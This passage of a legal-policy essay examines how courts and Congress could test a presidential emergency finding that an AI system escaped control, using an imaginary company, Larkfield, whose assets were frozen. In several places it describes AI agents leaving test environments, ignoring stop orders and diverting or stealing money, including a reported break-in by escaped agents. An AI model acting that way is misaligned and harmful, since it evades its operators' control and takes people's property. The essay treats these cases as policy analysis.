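It therefore makes sense for Larkfield to spend the first month seeking a licence to pay wages and rent, and to ask for a court order if OFAC stalls. A judge can grant that order without deciding who is right. If it can pay its staff, Larkfield might last until the court rules on OFAC's file, the one ruling it has a good chance of winning.

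### When one company wins

A victory for Larkfield would not lift the freeze for anyone else. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc.* (2025), the Supreme Court reviewed injunctions against an executive order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States. Three trial judges had blocked the order for everyone in the country. The Court held, six to three, that federal courts probably lack the power to do this, and it narrowed the injunctions to what the plaintiffs with standing needed. It did not decide whether the order was lawful.

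Justice Barrett's opinion allows "complete relief" for each plaintiff. A pregnant plaintiff has complete relief once a court protects her own child, even if other people's children remain unprotected. Larkfield would have it once its own accounts reopened. Customers with money in those accounts might also benefit, since the Court accepts that an injunction can incidentally help people who aren't plaintiffs. Another AI company whose assets OFAC froze on the same day would get no relief from Larkfield's injunction.

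This matters most if the escape never happened. A judge might be convinced that the emergency was fictional and still be able to unblock only Larkfield. OFAC could keep freezing other companies' assets, and every bank would have to comply. Each company would have to bring its own suit, perhaps before a judge who was less convinced or who treated the finding as a political question.

One way around this is a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. According to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, all nine justices accept that such a case can produce an injunction protecting a whole class, possibly a nationwide one. The plaintiffs must share a common question, such as whether the escape happened, which has the same answer for every company whose assets are frozen. Whether a company supported the escaped system has to be decided separately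 for each one, so a class action suits a challenge to an invented escape far better than a challenge to a freeze that stretches a real escape to cover a rival.

Larkfield alone can win by showing that its own file is empty, without challenging the emergency finding. A class of forty companies with forty different files would probably have to challenge the finding itself, where the precedents are weakest.

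The other route is the APA. SCOTUSblog noted after the ruling that challengers could still use it against agency directives that carry out a presidential order. If OFAC issued general rules defining who counts as supporting an uncontrolled AI system, a court might set those rules aside, and everyone they covered could benefit. OFAC could make that harder by listing companies one at a time instead of issuing general rules. The President's order would remain in force either way.

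## Laws that would let a court test the finding

Challengers do badly against the emergency finding largely because of how courts read statutes, which Congress can rewrite. *Franklin v. Massachusetts*, for instance, left a President's decisions outside the APA because Congress had not expressly included them. A law on AI freezes could include them, define what counts as an escape, and specify who has to prove it and how soon. Scholars disagree about whether judges should test the finding.

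### The argument over deference

The American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule made a well-known case for keeping judges out of emergencies in a 2007 book. In the excerpts in Opinio Juris' *Online Symposium* (2007), they argue that a judge should uphold an emergency measure if it has any rational basis. In their view, officials know more than judges about security, and a well-functioning government gives up liberty only when the added security is worth more. Governments still make mistakes, but judges have less information, so they cannot reliably identify those mistakes and "may only make things worse". Posner and Vermeule admit that how much more judges should defer in an emergency is "always a hard question", according to Opinio Juris' *Operationalizing the Deference Thesis* (2007).

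If a judge issues an injunction that mistakenly unfreezes money a runaway AI system has stolen, the system can move it within seconds, and the owners may never get it back.

But their theory fits an invented escape poorly. They wrote about constitutional claims, in which a judge weighs liberty against security, whereas a company that says the escape never happened asks the judge to decide a fact. They also define a well-functioning government as one that tries to serve the whole population, which rules out a President who uses an emergency to ruin a critic. They would probably reply that judges can't tell that President from an honest one, and they would often be right in the first weeks of a case like that of Larkfield, the imaginary company with 30 days of cash.

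Turner (2009), in *The Constitutional Foundation for Fact Deference in National Security Cases*, adds that a judge could unknowingly disrupt a secret operation. When Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, the United States took several days to condemn the invasion. According to Turner, Argentina was running a covert operation against Nicaraguan aggression at the time, and the United States did not want to lose its help. A judge who did not know this might have issued a ruling that offended Argentina and ended the operation. Turner also warns that reviewing documents for a lawsuit takes experts' time away from the threat. He accepts, though, that the case for deference weakens when fundamental rights are at stake.

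Opponents of deference answer that the executive has weaknesses of its own. *How Much Deference Should the President Get in Times of Crisis?*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, lists three: small groups of like-minded advisers are prone to error, the executive tends to restrict liberty too much, and it tends to think too short-term. Another article on the blog points out that generalist judges already decide cases about nuclear waste and financial regulation, where officials also know more than they do.

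Posner and Vermeule reject the claim that emergency measures tend to outlast emergencies, and say American history offers no evidence for it. The Brennan Center counted 51 active national emergencies on 5 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Somin Urges Congress to Set Tighter Limits on U.S. Emergency Powers* (2026). The count is some evidence against their view, although a long emergency isn't necessarily mistaken; Iran's government, for example, is still hostile to the United States after 47 years.

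The dispute over deference has sharpened because the officials whose knowledge justified it may no longer shape the finding. McCord (2025), in *Deference to the Executive*, says that courts deferred because career professionals with access to intelligence were advising Presidents, and that the time for so much deference is over. One example is President Trump's use of the Alien Enemies Act against alleged members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang. The Act covers invasions by a foreign government as well as declared wars. But a declassified intelligence assessment, quoted by Just Security, found that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang, so a judge who deferred to the President would have gone against the experts.

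### Which facts officials know better

In *National Security Fact Deference*, Chesney (2009) complains that judges tend to settle these disputes with "clichés", and he proposes deciding them one fact at a time. A judge would ask separately whether the executive has better information and whether it has better expertise, then require the executive to show that it "actually and reliably exploited" those advantages. Under that test, a President who ignored his intelligence service's conclusions could not use the service's advantages to justify deference. Chesney thinks other legal rules can deal with secrecy better than deference can.

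Chesney also argues that if the executive shares its information, the judge may be as well placed as an official to weigh it. Turner doubts this, because the executive cannot share some of the most important information and a judge might need weeks to absorb the rest.

A claim that an AI system is out of control combines several facts, and the case for deference differs for each:

| Fact in dispute | Who is likely to have the evidence | Case for deference |
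|---|---|---|
| The system left its test environment | The developer and the companies whose servers it used | Weak, unless officials have collected and studied the logs |
| Its operators cannot stop it | The developer's engineers | Weak to moderate, since the answer can change within hours |
| A foreign government is directing it | Intelligence agencies | Strong |
| It will cause serious harm if it continues | Nobody has much, because this is a prediction | Moderate, mainly because voters can hold a President responsible for the choice |
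| Freezing a particular account will help | The banks and OFAC | Moderate, if OFAC has traced the money |

The government has little claim to know best whether an AI system escaped at all, so the argument for deferring to it about an invented escape is weak. The argument would be much stronger if the escape were real and the President blamed a foreign intelligence service for it. Joshua Braver, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, draws a similar line for the Insurrection Act, which lets a President use troops at home. As The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) summarizes his view, courts owe no deference on whether the Act's conditions exist, but may owe some on whether troops are a necessary response.

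### Defining the emergency

A definition gives the judge something to compare with the facts. Definitions were decisive in both the second tariff case, under Section 122, and the Canadian convoy case. But the judges in the Section 122 case accepted every fact the President had stated. A definition alone would therefore let a court reject a finding that described the wrong kind of event, but not one in which the President lied about the facts. For a court to reject that finding too, the law must also require that the event actually happened.

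Kevin Frazier proposed in an October 2026 piece for the Cato Institute that governors should need "objective, verifiable findings" before using emergency powers over AI. Rising public anxiety would not be enough, nor would a laboratory's warning that no outsider had checked. He suggested tying the powers to particular kinds of incident, such as an AI system disrupting the power grid. His proposals concern state law, but Congress could use the same approach.

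How easily a court could test a finding under the AI Kill Switch Act would depend on which ground the government used. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026), the bill's shutdown power would cover either a loss-of-control event or unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A judge can check the number of deaths or the amount of damage. But the $60 million that Brightwater's agents stole in the imaginary case is below the threshold, so the government would have to rely on loss of control. That depends on whether the system was pursuing a goal nobody intended, which is much harder to establish from server logs.

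The usual objection to a precise definition is that legislators write it with the last emergency in mind, and the next one may look different.

### Evidence from outside the White House

IEEPA already requires the President to report to Congress, but he can meet that duty by describing the threat. A stronger law would make him publish the underlying evidence within days and hold the government to that evidence in court. Access to such evidence decided the census case. For an AI escape, the evidence might include server logs, a record of the payments the AI made, and a record of each attempt to stop it.

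Publishing logs could show attackers how the agents got out. Turner also compares intelligence to a jigsaw puzzle, in which a harmless-looking document may supply the missing piece. The law could address most of these risks by requiring a public summary and giving the full record to the judge and the owner's cleared representatives.

Reporting and audit laws could produce some of the evidence before anyone wants to freeze an account. The Kill Switch Act would require large AI companies to report incidents, according to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026). *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* describes the Frontier Act as combining incident reports with independent audits. If Brightwater had a duty to report an escape but reported nothing, a judge would want to know why.

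Frazier would also let emergency powers depend on a finding by a technical body independent of the company whose system was involved. To stop a false presidential finding, the body would have to be independent of the President too. In Canada, the lack of a supporting assessment from the intelligence service helped the challengers. In the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, the risk assessment came from the official negotiating the contract.

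METR and Redwood needed more than six weeks to publish their account of the Hugging Face break-in, so if the law required a certificate before any freeze, the money would disappear while the certifying body did its work. A better law would allow the freeze at once and end it if no certificate followed within a fixed period. The certificate would have to cover a much simpler question than METR's report did, such as whether the system entered computers it had no permission to use. The body would still be vulnerable to pressure from whoever appoints and pays its members, and many qualified engineers have worked for the laboratories they would be judging.

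### Telling judges how hard to look

If a statute lists conditions without saying who decides whether they exist, judges may defer anyway. The law that lets a President take control of state National Guard troops requires an invasion, a rebellion, or an inability to enforce federal law with regular forces. According to an article republished by the Cato Institute, the appeals court for the western states held that President Trump's assessment of whether the third condition was met deserved high deference. The article argues that if courts defer about whether an "invasion" or "emergency" exists, those words no longer limit anything.

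Ilya Somin, a law professor who helped bring the V.O.S. tariff case, wrote three days after the Supreme Court's ruling that the justices had left this issue open (*My New Dispatch Article on the Tariff Decision, its Implications*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). He wants courts to "demand proof" of an emergency (*Rethinking Conservative Approaches to Executive Power*, The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) and Congress to write that kind of review into the statutes. One sentence might be enough: "The court shall decide without deference whether the event occurred." Stating that the APA covers the President's finding would also help, because it would answer *Franklin*.

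Turner would object that neither Congress nor the courts may take over discretion that the Constitution gives the President. That argument is serious for diplomacy and troops but weaker for a peacetime freeze, because the President's power to block a bank account comes mainly from IEEPA, and Congress can attach conditions to a power it grants.

Robert Tsai suggests a milder approach in *Manufactured Emergencies*. Courts would keep deferring to officials who act in good faith, but would stop when there is reason to believe they are lying about an emergency or have grossly exaggerated it. Judges might find this easier to accept. But a challenger needs some evidence of the lie before a judge will look for more. In the version of the Larkfield case where the escape never happened, nobody outside the bank has any evidence until the bank admits its mistake on day 20.

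### A hearing within days

Better rules of review do little for a company that closes before its hearing. A statute could require a hearing within seven days of a freeze and put the burden of proof on the government. It could also create a standing list of security-cleared lawyers and engineers, so that Larkfield would not lose a week looking for someone allowed to read the file. Britain already uses security-cleared special advocates.

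The main objection is that the facts may not be known in time. A week after the Hugging Face break-in began, even OpenAI did not know that the agents were its own. A judge who had to rule on the escape that early could end a justified freeze for lack of proof.

Two hearings would reduce that risk. In the first week, the judge would ask what connects this account to the alleged escape, and order payments for wages and rent. OFAC should be able to explain the connection immediately, since it presumably had a reason for choosing the account. About three weeks later, the judge would decide whether the escape happened.

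### Expiry and the bills in Congress

Most reform proposals rely on Congress more than on courts. In *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026), Somin mainly proposes that emergencies end quickly unless Congress votes to extend them. EconoTimes reports that he would let a declaration under the NEA last 10 to 14 days, depending on whether Congress is in session, and limit action under IEEPA to 30 or 60 days. He would also let courts examine whether sanctions respond to an "unusual and extraordinary threat".

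Other proposals set different periods. The Brennan Center wants declarations to end after 30 days unless Congress approves them. Earlier Cato Institute proposals allowed 20 days for declarations generally and 90 for those under IEEPA. Frazier suggests about 14 days for a governor's AI emergency, with a new vote and fresh evidence for each renewal. Larkfield would still have cash if the freeze ended after 14 days, but would have run out by day 60.

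Somin would also allow IEEPA sanctions only against authoritarian states, not democratic allies. If Congress extended that rule to private property, it would invalidate Larkfield's freeze, whose only foreign links are a Norwegian investor and a Finnish server company. The rule might also prevent a freeze on money that a real runaway system had hidden in Finland.

States have some experience with expiry dates. In 2021, after disputes over COVID-19 restrictions, Pennsylvania's voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature extends them. Frazier thinks such reforms were needlessly partisan because they came after governors had used the powers, and he wants rules for AI in place beforehand.

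An expiry date has two weaknesses. First, a thief who knows when the freeze will end can wait for it, unless prosecutors have obtained an ordinary court order against the stolen money by then. Second, a frightened Congress may approve a false finding, and a challenger would then face an emergency that both elected branches supported. In 1933 Congress endorsed Roosevelt's bank closure within three days, and it might have done so even if the bank runs had been invented.

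In June 2023 Senator Mike Lee, a Republican, introduced a bill with Democratic support that would have required Congress to approve national emergencies. The Senate referred it to a committee, and it lapsed when that Congress ended. Similar ideas have support across the political spectrum. In *Examining Potential Reforms of Emergency Powers*, testimony from the conservative Heritage Foundation, Canaparo (2022) argued that Congress should usually keep the power to declare emergencies. Yet the weak termination rules of 1985 were still in force when Somin published his article in November 2026.

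A Democratic majority takes control of the House in January 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Prosecutor Warns Supreme Court Will Face New Democratic House Check*. That may get a bill to a vote. But the President could veto any limit on his own powers, so reform would need either his consent or a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

### Paying for mistakes

A law could also require the government to pay compensation if it fails to prove its case. Judge Easterbrook mentioned a claim for compensation as Global Relief's remedy if its freeze proved invalid, but a plaintiff who wins under the APA gets no damages, and the bank is immune. A private party that obtains a preliminary injunction normally has to put up security for the losses it may cause, but the federal rules exempt the government.

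A company's right to compensation should not depend on proving bad faith, because an honest mistake costs it just as much and is far easier to prove. Critics could fairly object that taxpayers would pay instead of the officials responsible, and that fear of a large bill might make a cautious official hesitate during a real theft. Compensation would also come too late to save Larkfield unless the law let the company pay its staff in the meantime.

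### A redrafted trigger

Suppose Congress is considering this sentence: "The President may block property whenever he determines that loss of control over an AI system threatens national security." Under *Martin v. Mott*, the word "determines" would probably end Larkfield's challenge to the finding. A version that a court could test might say:

1. The President may block property only if a loss-of-control event has occurred.
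2. Such an event occurs when an AI system enters computers it has no permission to use, keeps acting for an hour after its operator orders it to stop, and takes or tries to take at least $10 million.
3. The freeze covers only money the system moved and the accounts of people who knowingly helped it.
4. The freeze ends after seven days unless an independent technical board certifies, from the records of the computers involved, that the event occurred.
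5. If anyone sues, the government must prove that the event occurred, and the court decides without deference.

In the invented escape, the software that sent the duplicate payments never left the bank's systems, and nobody told it to stop. The board would ask the bank, Brightwater and the Finnish server company for their records and find no trace of an intruder. Anyone forging evidence of one would need matching records from all three companies. Without a certificate, the freeze would end while Larkfield still had 23 days of cash. If the board gave in to pressure and certified the escape, the government would have to prove in court that it happened. Larkfield would no longer need Brightwater's complete records to show that nothing had happened, because a gap in the records would count against the government.

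The new wording would also help Larkfield if the escape were real, because clause 3 does not cover a company that merely rents servers from the same supplier as the agents.

But clause 2 would not cover a system that escaped unnoticed. OpenAI did not notice the Hugging Face break-in until days after it ended, so it could not have ordered the agents to stop during the attack. If those agents had been emptying bank accounts, the President could not have used this law. Congress could fix that by adding "or keeps acting for an hour without its operator's knowledge". The bank's duplicate payments would still fall outside the definition, because the software stayed on the bank's own computers.

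The amended clause would still not cover an AI agent that a bank has authorized to make payments and that quietly starts diverting them, because the agent never enters a computer it has no permission to use. Congress could delete the words about permission, but then a President could argue that the duplicate payments qualified if they were large enough. Accepting the gap is probably better, since a bank can cut off its own agent and ask an ordinary court to freeze the stolen money. Those remedies would work poorly, though, if the same agent were working inside hundreds of banks and began diverting payments from all of them in one afternoon.
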